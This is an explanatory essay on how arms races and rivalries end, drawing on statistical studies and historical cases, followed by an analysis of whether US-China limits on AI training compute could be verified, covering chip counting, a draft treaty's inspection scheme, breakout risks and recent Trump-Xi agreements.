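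Satellites can still count silos and submarines, as they could in 1972, but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. Both countries have missiles with room for more. Two days before the treaty expired, Rose Gottemoeller, its chief American negotiator, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia could sprint ahead in loading extra warheads if the United States ignored Putin's offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

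## What statistical studies find about how rivalries and arms races end

Historians write about rare events such as the Washington treaty and the Reykjavik summit, and a handful of such cases can support almost any theory of what ends an arms race. Political scientists have tried to get better evidence by listing the arms races or rivalries of the past two centuries, recording what happened in each, and testing which conditions came before an ending. They have done this far more often for rivalries than for arms races, and much of the research on arms races is about whether they lead to war, not how they end.

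### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71. Critics soon found problems with nearly every step of his method. Wallace never published the index he used to identify races, so nobody could reproduce it, and his formula probably counted build-ups by one side alone as races. He also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, including the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way.

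Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a simpler rule. He counted a mutual build-up if both states' military spending had grown by at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before a dispute, and found almost no link with war. In 1997 Susan Sample tried many combinations of arms-race measures and dispute lists and found a link again, though a much weaker one than Wallace had found. The table includes one of her tests, along with newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals.

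| Data | Wars after a build-up | Wars without one | Wars expected after a build-up if it made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 7 |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 2 |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 6 |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 8 |

Diehl found three wars where two were expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in the newest data would arise by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries if every confrontation were independent. The same rivals clash repeatedly, so the confrontations are not independent, but the gap is still hard to dismiss.

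About four in five confrontations after a build-up did not become wars. An arms race may include several confrontations, so the risk of war over the whole race is higher than the risk in each one. If there were three, each with a 21 per cent risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 51 per cent.

The findings depend heavily on how researchers measure a race. Britain's naval budget grew by nearly 9 per cent a year between 1908 and 1912, during its race with Germany. But if the army took half of all defence spending and its budget stayed flat, total spending grew by less than 5 per cent a year and would not count as a race under Diehl's rule. American defence spending even fell in the 1970s, while the United States was adding thousands of warheads.

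Tests that begin with disputes can also miss successful deterrence. Suppose 100 pairs of racing states have 10 disputes and 3 wars, while 100 other pairs have 40 disputes and 4 wars. Disputes are three times as likely to become wars among the racing states, yet those states fight fewer wars. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) addressed this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without reference to disputes. Their list has 71 races, according to peacesciencer's public data file *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, while Huntington's had thirteen. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, so the races did not appear to deter anyone. Military spending may still deter a little. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases bring "only modest gains in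 deterrence", and an increase that the rival matches would presumably bring less.

The harder objection is that hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight, so the arms may not cause the wars. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl concluded that rivalry accounts for much of the link between arms races and war. In an invented example, 100 disputes are between rivals and 100 are between other states. Whether or not the states have raced, 20 per cent of the disputes between rivals become wars, as do 4 per cent of the others. A race comes before 50 of the disputes between rivals but only 5 of the others. Overall, 19 per cent of disputes after a race would become wars, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, even though the races had no effect.

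Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the newer data in the table cover only rivals and the gap is still there. But some rivals are much more hostile than others, and the most hostile may also be the most likely to race. Nioutsikos proposes dividing each pair's history into periods with and without rivalry, setting a normal level of military spending for each period, and looking for mutual build-ups above that level. Historians would still have to work out whether the two states were arming against each other.

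On this evidence, slowing an arms race probably makes war somewhat less likely, but most of the danger comes from the rivalry.

### Thirty-four rivalries or 290

Researchers disagree about which states have been rivals. The number of rivalries ranges from 34 to 290 depending on the definition, and Cox (2010) reports in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End* that only 23 appear in all six of the main data sets.

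Many researchers identify rivalries by counting militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. D. Scott Bennett's 1996 list requires five such disputes over 25 years, connected by a clear issue. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2008) relies mainly on how governments saw each other, and identifies 173 rivalries in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Some lists include the United States and Haiti because American forces occupied Haiti, but the book excludes them because Washington did not regard Haiti as a threat.

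How a study defines rivalry affects what it can find. States listed as rivals because they see each other that way may never have fought, and may find it easier to reconcile than states listed because of their disputes, which have already failed several times to settle their quarrel peacefully.

### What a hazard model does

Most statistical studies of how rivalries end use hazard models, which are also common in medical studies of patient survival. The hazard is the chance that a rivalry that has lasted until a given year will end in that year. Researchers estimate how much each condition, such as a shared enemy or a change of regime, raises or lowers that chance. They can include rivalries that were still going when the data ended by counting them as having lasted at least that long.

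If each rivalry had a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, about 60 per cent would last another ten years. If some condition doubled that chance to 10 per cent, about 35 per cent would.

*Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* (Bennett, 1996) treats the end of a rivalry as a bargain that governments reach when both prefer the available settlement to continuing the rivalry. An outside threat should make them more willing to accept a mediocre settlement. In data from 1816 to 1988, Bennett found that rivalries were more likely to end when the rivals faced outside military threats and when the issues between them mattered less. Neither the balance of power between the rivals nor whether they had fought a war made a difference.

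The first result fits Britain's reconciliation with France and Russia before 1914, when all three were worried about Germany. The result on the balance of power is discouraging for a government that hopes to end a rivalry by outbuilding the other side. Britain outbuilt Germany, and this slowed the naval race but did not end the rivalry.

Most lists counted a rivalry as over after a certain number of years without a militarised dispute. Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, objected that this ignores when the rivals settle the issues between them, and he also looked for treaties and public statements that recorded a settlement. This changed many end dates and the results of a statistical test that used them.

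A researcher could date the end of the rivalry between Chile and Argentina to 1902, with the Pacts of May, or to 1984, when they signed a treaty over the Beagle Channel. The choice determines whether a study records the rivalry as ending as soon as the two countries settled their main border dispute or as continuing for another 82 years. Changing a few dates like this could alter the result of a study with only several dozen rivalries.

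In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), Bennett tested the main explanations together on 63 enduring rivalries. He found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issues were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end. The evidence for security concerns had looked strong two years earlier, but now depended on how he measured them. Some causes also seemed to work differently before and after the Second World War, so nineteenth-century patterns may not apply to nuclear powers.

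He also found that the hazard rose as rivalries grew older. His Weibull model makes the hazard proportional to t raised to the power p − 1, where t is the rivalry's age and p is estimated from the data. If p were 1.5, for example, a forty-year-old rivalry would be twice as likely to end in a given year as a ten-year-old one. This may mean that rivals grow tired, but part of such a pattern can come from how rivalries are defined, because a list that requires 25 years of disputes cannot include a rivalry that ended after ten. Bennett reduced this problem by counting a rivalry's age only from when the pair had had enough disputes to qualify.

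Later researchers used hazard models to look more closely at domestic and international institutions. Prins and Daxecker (2007), in *Committed To Peace*, found that rivalries were more likely to end after a change toward democracy, and that they were shorter when both states belonged to international organisations with procedures for settling disputes. They argue that such institutions create worse consequences for breaking a promise. They got similar results from two lists of rivalries, which is reassuring because the lists overlap so little.

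### Shocks and expectations

Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl argued in 1995 that rivalries are so stable that they rarely end without a political shock. They count world wars, large shifts in power or territory, civil wars and regime changes as shocks. The theory is plausible because governments build armies, alliances and careers around a rivalry, and a shock can disrupt all three at once. But it is difficult to test fairly because shocks are common.

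To establish that shocks help end rivalries, researchers must show that endings are more common after shocks than at other times. Showing that most rivalries ended after a shock isn't enough, because many would do so by chance. If each of two states has a 3 per cent chance of a domestic shock every year, the chance of at least one in the ten years before an ending is 46 per cent even if shocks have no effect. Counting world wars as shocks would raise it further. Bennett's 1998 results on whether endings are more common after shocks changed with the way he measured shocks.

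The result also depends on how far back a researcher looks for shocks. Chile had a civil war in 1891, almost eleven years before the Pacts of May. If she searches the previous ten years, she finds that Chile and Argentina made peace without a shock of their own, but if she searches fifteen, the civil war supports the theory. She might also be tempted to add events to her list of shocks after learning the outcome. The Chernobyl disaster looks like a shock because the Cold War ended a few years later, but few people would remember it as a turning point in the rivalry if Gorbachev had continued the arms race.

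A shock can also start a rivalry or make it worse. The First World War ended the naval race between Britain and Germany and helped lead to a new one between Britain, Japan and the United States. The depression that began in 1929 helped the London naval conference succeed, but it also helped the officers who later took Japan out of the treaties.

Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, in *How Rivalries End* (2013), treat a shock as only the first step in ending a rivalry. It weakens the habits that keep a policy going. At least one government must then come to see its rival as less threatening or competitive, and make a conciliatory move. The rival has to respond, and both must keep up the effort because old expectations can easily return. In *Shocks, expectancy revision, and the de-escalation of protracted conflicts* (2000), an earlier study of the Israelis and Palestinians, Rasler also gave a role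 to pressure from third parties and to leaders willing to promote a new policy.

The 2013 book examines 32 attempts at de-escalation in ten conflicts, from Egypt and Israel to the two Koreas. Its theory allows for failure at any stage and explains why so many shocks don't lead to de-escalation. But researchers usually have to infer from what governments did next whether expectations changed. If peace is the evidence that expectations changed, the theory is hard to disprove. Diaries and meeting records written at the time are better evidence, but they exist for only a few cases.

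Gorbachev's case fits part of the theory well, because records of his change of mind predate his largest concessions. The part about reciprocity fits less well, because until 1991 the United States gave him little beyond a promise not to exploit his concessions, and he kept making them anyway.

Cox argues that one shock is usually too little. In his theory, a government reconsiders a rivalry after repeated failure both abroad and at home, when hawks have lost credibility and doves can take over policy. He compares two rivalries that ended with two that did not:

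- **Egypt and Israel.** Egypt lost the 1967 war and had serious domestic problems, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser used the crisis to remove his hard-line opponents. Israel did not respond to Egypt's overtures until after the war of 1973, which it won but which shook its confidence. They made peace in 1979.
- **Syria and Israel.** Syria also changed its policy after 1967 and got a more moderate leader, Hafiz al-Asad, but the two governments found no terms that both would accept.
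- **Peru and Chile.** Both had trouble at home and abroad in the 1920s. President Augusto Leguía removed the opponents of peace from Peru's government, and in 1929 the two countries settled the dispute over Tacna and Arica that the Pacts of May had left open.
- **Peru and Ecuador.** Ecuador was ready to soften its position after a diplomatic defeat and a revolution in 1925. But Peru had already obtained much of the land it wanted from Colombia, so it had little reason to bargain.

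Cox includes cases in which peace did not follow, so he can show that failure at home and abroad does not guarantee peace. He claims only that such failure is necessary for peace, but four cases are too few to establish this. The Soviet Union of the 1980s fits his theory, since it had a struggling economy, a losing war in Afghanistan and a deployment of SS-20s that even Gromyko came to regret. Germany in 1912 does not fit, because Tirpitz remained in charge of naval policy after the country's setbacks over Morocco and at sea.

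### Borders and the land that makes its owner stronger

Rider and Owsiak (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination*, find that rivals who settle their border are more likely to end their rivalry. The rivalry seldom ends at once, but crises first become shorter and less severe, as they did between Chile and Argentina. Rider and Owsiak find little evidence that it matters whether the neighbours are democracies, allies or equals in power, which seems to conflict with Prins and Daxecker's results on democracy.

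Border settlements do less to end a rivalry when the land contains what Rider and Owsiak call "power endowments", such as a strategic position that would make its owner stronger. A state that gives up its only defensible pass may lose more than the land, because its rival can then threaten and demand more in later disputes. The rival's promise not to use this advantage is hard to believe. In these cases, negotiation and mediation do not generally make a border settlement more likely. Arbitration and other legal methods still help, though less than they do elsewhere.

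Chile and Argentina had this problem in a mild form until 1893, when they ruled out claims on each other's ocean. The same problem can arise even when no land is at stake, whenever a concession changes the balance of power. One example is the promise of neutrality that Bethmann wanted from Britain in 1912.

### The leader who moves first

The domestic results in Bennett's 1998 study do not show which domestic changes matter. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* examines changes in the groups that keep a leader in power, rather than changes in the constitution, and finds that a rivalry is much more likely to end after such a change. This would help explain the 1930 London Naval Treaty, signed soon after Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government replaced the Conservatives. But a change of coalition can also worsen a rivalry. Japan's navy, for example, became more hostile to the United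 States as the fleet faction took control.

New leaders can also make an arms race more likely. According to *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), races are most likely when the stakes are high, as in a territorial dispute, and the rivals are unsure of each other, as when a leader has just taken office. Both results could be true, because a new leader makes the future less certain, which frightens a cautious rival but gives a hopeful one a reason to test whether relations can improve.

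Leaders who try to conciliate a rival risk losing office. *When Doves Cry* (Colaresi 2004) studied how long leaders kept power between 1950 and 1990, using the same family of methods as the hazard models. Leaders who offered cooperation that a rival did not return were more likely to lose office than leaders who took a harder line. This risk can keep a rivalry going even when both leaders want to end it, because neither wants to go first. It also makes a conciliatory move more convincing, because the leader risks losing office by making it.

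Hawks face less suspicion at home when they propose a deal with a rival. Suppose voters think there is a 30 per cent chance that a deal would be wise. They expect a dove to propose a deal every time it is wise and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't, so a dove's proposal raises their estimate to only 35 per cent. They expect a hawk to propose a deal 60 per cent of the time when it is wise and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, so a hawk's proposal raises their estimate to 84 per cent.

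Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that this advantage depends on elections. An autocrat does not need to persuade voters, so a dove can act on his own preferences, and foreign governments like dealing with him because he is eager for an agreement. The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Goldfien examines two such pairs, Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. The records of both pairs support his account of why the leaders valued each other. But he chose cases where rivals made peace, so these cases cannot show how often similar pairs fail.

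He also expects a hawkish reputation to matter less when a leader answers to a well-informed elite instead of voters. Japan may be a counterexample. Its naval officers knew the balance of forces as well as anyone, yet Tomosaburo Kato, the admiral who had won approval for the eight-eight fleet, persuaded them to accept limits in 1922, while Hamaguchi, a civilian, provoked a revolt with better terms in 1930. Japan is an imperfect test because it had elections and party cabinets in both years, but a leader's standing with the officers clearly mattered.

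### Slightly better than a coin toss

*Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026) gives figures on 139 rivalries since 1815, drawn from a book by Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly. In 76 of them (55 per cent), which Echevarria calls the peaceful endings, the competition eased without either side losing its capacity to compete. In another 62, one side lost that capacity, in 48 cases because of a decisive defeat or an economic or political collapse. These categories add up to 138, not 139. In almost all of the remaining cases, one side gave up without a fight. Echevarria counts 14 of these in *What is Strategic Rivalry?* (2026) and 15 in *Strategic Rivalries*.

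The figure of 55 per cent (76 of 139) understates how often rivals avoid a war, because it leaves out the 14 that conceded without fighting. Including them raises the total to 90, or 65 per cent. Some of the collapses may also have happened without a war between the rivals. Echevarria describes the fall of the Soviet Union as a collapse under pressure, so the 76 may not include the end of the Cold War, the best-known peaceful ending of the twentieth century.

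He concludes that the United States should try to weaken the capacity of China, Russia and Iran to compete, because none of the three seems willing to de-escalate. The percentages alone don't support that advice, because they show how rivalries ended but not whether pressure ended them or how often it led to war instead. Bennett's 1996 study found that the balance of power did not affect when rivalries ended. This is evidence against the strategy, though the study did not test deliberate attempts to weaken a rival.

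Rivalries that end can also resume. By Echevarria's dating, the American rivalry with China stopped in 1972 and resumed in 1996, and the one with Moscow stopped in 1991 and resumed after 2007. A data set that ended in 2000 would have counted the end of the Cold War as a success because the rivalry with Moscow had not yet resumed.

### Arms races that stop inside a rivalry

There is much less research on how arms races end. The 2013 study was one of the first to test systematically what causes them. Researchers could fit a hazard model to the start and end years in the list of 71 races, but those years do not show whether a race stopped because of a treaty, a shortage of money or a war. Researchers would have to code those reasons case by case, and would face the same disputes over dates and definitions. For now, anyone who wants statistical evidence on how arms races end has to extrapolate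 from rivalries.

That reasoning fits Chile and Argentina, which settled their border dispute and ended their arms race at the same time. It also fits the superpowers after 1985, whose race slowed as their leaders changed their views of each other. It fits the Washington treaty only in the case of Britain and the United States, which had no serious quarrel left and never resumed their naval race. Japan and the United States remained rivals and went to war in 1941.

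Studies of how rivalries end can miss the end or easing of an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped competing in missile defences with the ABM Treaty in 1972 but remained rivals for almost twenty years, so a study of rivalries would not count this as an ending. The naval race between Britain and Germany eased in 1912–13, but a list of rivalries would record only that the two countries went to war.

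## Whether limits on AI could be verified

An arms race can ease while the rivals remain hostile, so the United States and China might limit AI without first settling their other disputes. Each would still want proof that the other was complying. In past arms races, rivals could count battleships in shipyards and missile silos in satellite photos. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chips that train and run AI systems, known as compute, and most proposals for an agreement start with compute.

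### What there is to count

Developers train an AI system by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Larger runs have generally produced more capable systems, so limiting FLOP would roughly limit how capable a system could become.

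Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts them in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of that size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

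The chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a disguised site holding 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

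Counting chips is also not enough to verify limits on AI. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new system or running an old one for customers. The weights of a finished system are a computer file that anyone with access can copy. AI also improves through better algorithms, which researchers can often develop with little hardware. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. A limit on compute alone might therefore push developers to work on algorithms instead, much as the 1972 freeze on launchers left the superpowers free to add warheads.

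### A draft agreement, from inventory to air strikes

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Companies had already trained dozens of models above the higher limit. The paper cites the Washington treaty, which also set limits below what its members already had.

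Within 120 days, each country would give a joint technical body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The requirement is modeled on the ship lists in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and on START, under which the superpowers exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites.

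All clusters larger than 16 H100 chips would have to be in declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The precedent is the INF Treaty's monitoring of the Votkinsk missile plant.

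The next step is to record what the chips do. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some to check that the results matched. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished system does, so slower cables could block forbidden training while still letting finished systems run. If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already watches them with more than 1,400 cameras.

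To find undeclared sites, the draft copies the ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means and offers whistleblowers asylum. It also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The chemical convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse, although no country has ever demanded such an inspection. The possible veto is the draft's main weakness because the two rivals would most need to inspect each other, although using it would itself look suspicious.

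A country suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The proposal cites the sanctions, cyberattack and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme. But neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so this threat is more believable against smaller countries.

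### A high ceiling is easier to check

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set a ceiling on training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The choice of ceiling largely determines whether satellites are enough to verify compliance. The table takes the training times that Scher and colleagues calculated and extends them to the higher ceiling.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Visible to satellites if undisguised? |
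|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Doubtful |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | No |

A site small enough to escape satellite detection would need more than three years to exceed a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in under two weeks. The 2025 draft sets the lower limit because nobody can predict at what size a training run becomes dangerous, and because each FLOP is expected to yield more capability over time. It therefore depends heavily on sales records, informants and inspections.

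### The ceiling has to keep falling

Researchers can measure that improvement by finding newer models that match older ones with less training compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a reduction of about 3.5-fold per year, or a halving every 6.6 months, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This is probably the best estimate, because it counts improvements made after the initial training and closely matches an earlier estimate.

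Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because systems of that size are dangerous. Two years later, after the compute needed for a given capability has halved 3.6 times, a developer could build an equally able system with about 8 × 10²² FLOP, one-twelfth of the original compute and below the ban's limit. A cluster of 16 H100s could then train it in two months instead of two years.

| Yearly reduction | Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Time until the system needs only 10²² FLOP |
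|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1/9 | 4.2 years |
| 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1/12 | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1/3,600 | 1.1 years |

At 10²² FLOP the system would escape even the draft's requirement for approval.

A steady rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few large changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It also found much smaller gains in small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over ten years might be only 20-fold, against an estimated 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Small hidden clusters may therefore benefit less than the table suggests, although 10¹⁶ FLOP is a millionth of the lowest limit in the draft. Sudden jumps are a worse problem for a treaty, because a ceiling that had worked for years could fail within months.

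Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. The alternative is to restrict research, which the draft also does. Scher lists 28 methods that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and AI programs that search a company's code for forbidden work. He estimates that at most tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough to watch. Researchers would also eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to test their ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But AI systems are taking over more of this research, and copies of them are much easier to hide than scientists.

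### Inspectors learn more than they need to

The draft would require a developer to show inspectors all its training code and data before any run that falls between the two limits. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to data centres as it did to missile plants. Daley argues that AI makes the trade-off worse.

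He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size. Detailed records would reassure the monitoring country but also expose secrets, so the country being monitored would restrict access, leaving some doubt. Better AI tools could find more evidence of cheating in the same records, but they could also work out more of the secrets, giving that country a reason to restrict access further. Opponents of the agreement in each country would cite the remaining doubt and demand more inspection, which would put more secrets at risk.

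The INF Treaty avoided this problem at Votkinsk by using a machine that measured little more than the length of a rocket stage. An AI agreement would need an equally narrow inspection method. Daley mentions chips that could use cryptography to prove how an operator had used them without revealing the training process. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a determined government. Until then, they expect inspectors to need regular physical access, which exposes more information.

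### How compute growth shortens an agreement

Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to sustain each month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. It has less to learn from them as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and catches up sooner.

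Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If the rival catches a cheater in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating does not pay if the chance p of being caught in time satisfies:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p, the chance of detecting cheating within the catch-up time, to be at least 0.32. If monitors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, then p = 1 − e^(−mw) for a catch-up time of w months, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Halving the catch-up time doubles the required detection rate. In the model, monitoring costs each country 27 × m.

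| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth having only while its value exceeds 1, the payoff from racing. Its value drops to 1 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only to month 10.9. Closer rivals can catch up sooner. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement to work at the original monitoring cost.

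The inputs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. Some omissions make the model too optimistic. It leaves out the secrets that monitoring would expose, and it assumes that governments will accept a 68 per cent chance that a cheater succeeds, as long as cheating does not benefit the cheater on average. On the other hand, the dates depend on both countries continuing to add chips, and the 2025 draft would let its council cap chip production, which would push the dates back.

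### Leaving openly

A country could also expel the inspectors and start training. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI systems, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10²⁴ limit in an afternoon, whereas a country that left the Washington treaty needed years to build a battleship.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its large clusters in that time. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. They also discuss stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country shut down the other's chips. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, much as Chile and Argentina put their unfinished warships in British custody. Destroying the chips and closing the factories could lengthen breakout time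 to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. A longer notice period would better protect members from each other, but Finke wants them to be free to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

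### Can monitoring arrive in time?

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control declared chips and new production with available methods. In the worst case, they could cut a site's power or halt the few factories that make the chips. Chips already in hidden sites are harder to deal with, but chips typically last only a few years, so the hidden ones would matter less over time if governments controlled all new ones. Scher and colleagues believed their scheme would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but warned that delay would weaken it.

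Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more doubtful in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Private companies lead AI development, small laboratories contribute to it, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. They suggest it may be too early for arms control and governments could begin by sharing information about military AI. Their objections are strongest for software that armies already have and models whose weights are public, because counting chips would not remove either from use.

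Whether limits on new frontier systems could be verified depends largely on how quickly the compute needed to train them falls. If it falls 3.5-fold a year, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ in five and a half years, and a site with 1,000 chips could then train it in 12 days. Engineers would need two to five years to make chips secure, so they would finish just in time. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, governments would have about 20 months before a site that small could train such a system.

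## Whether changes in cost, belief or leadership could slow an AI race

Inspectors can help only after governments have agreed on something to inspect. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents, but neither had promised to build less. Earlier rivals agreed to build less when money ran short, voters complained, or one side made a large offer or gave up. They also did so when leaders settled the underlying quarrel, changed their minds or lost office. Most of these causes would be weaker in an AI race.

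### What Trump and Xi have agreed

President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

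Trump and Xi differed on limits for AI. Before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean without new guardrails. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety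 Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the September steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's research and include no verification or enforcement. The White House also has an accord with American AI companies, but it is voluntary and does not cover China.

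### A weapon with paying customers

Battleships earned no revenue, so taxpayers bore their whole cost, which gave Harding, Lloyd George and Tomosaburo Kato a financial reason to stop building them. AI companies, by contrast, sell their systems to businesses and the public, and investors cover much of the remaining cost because they expect larger sales later.

Richardson's equations suggest how much revenue from sales could intensify a race. In the example where two identical rivals settle at a level of 10, sales that recovered a tenth of the cost would lower the cost term from 1 to 0.9 and double the settled level to 20. If sales recovered a fifth, the cost term would fall to 0.8, equal to the reaction term, and the race would never settle.

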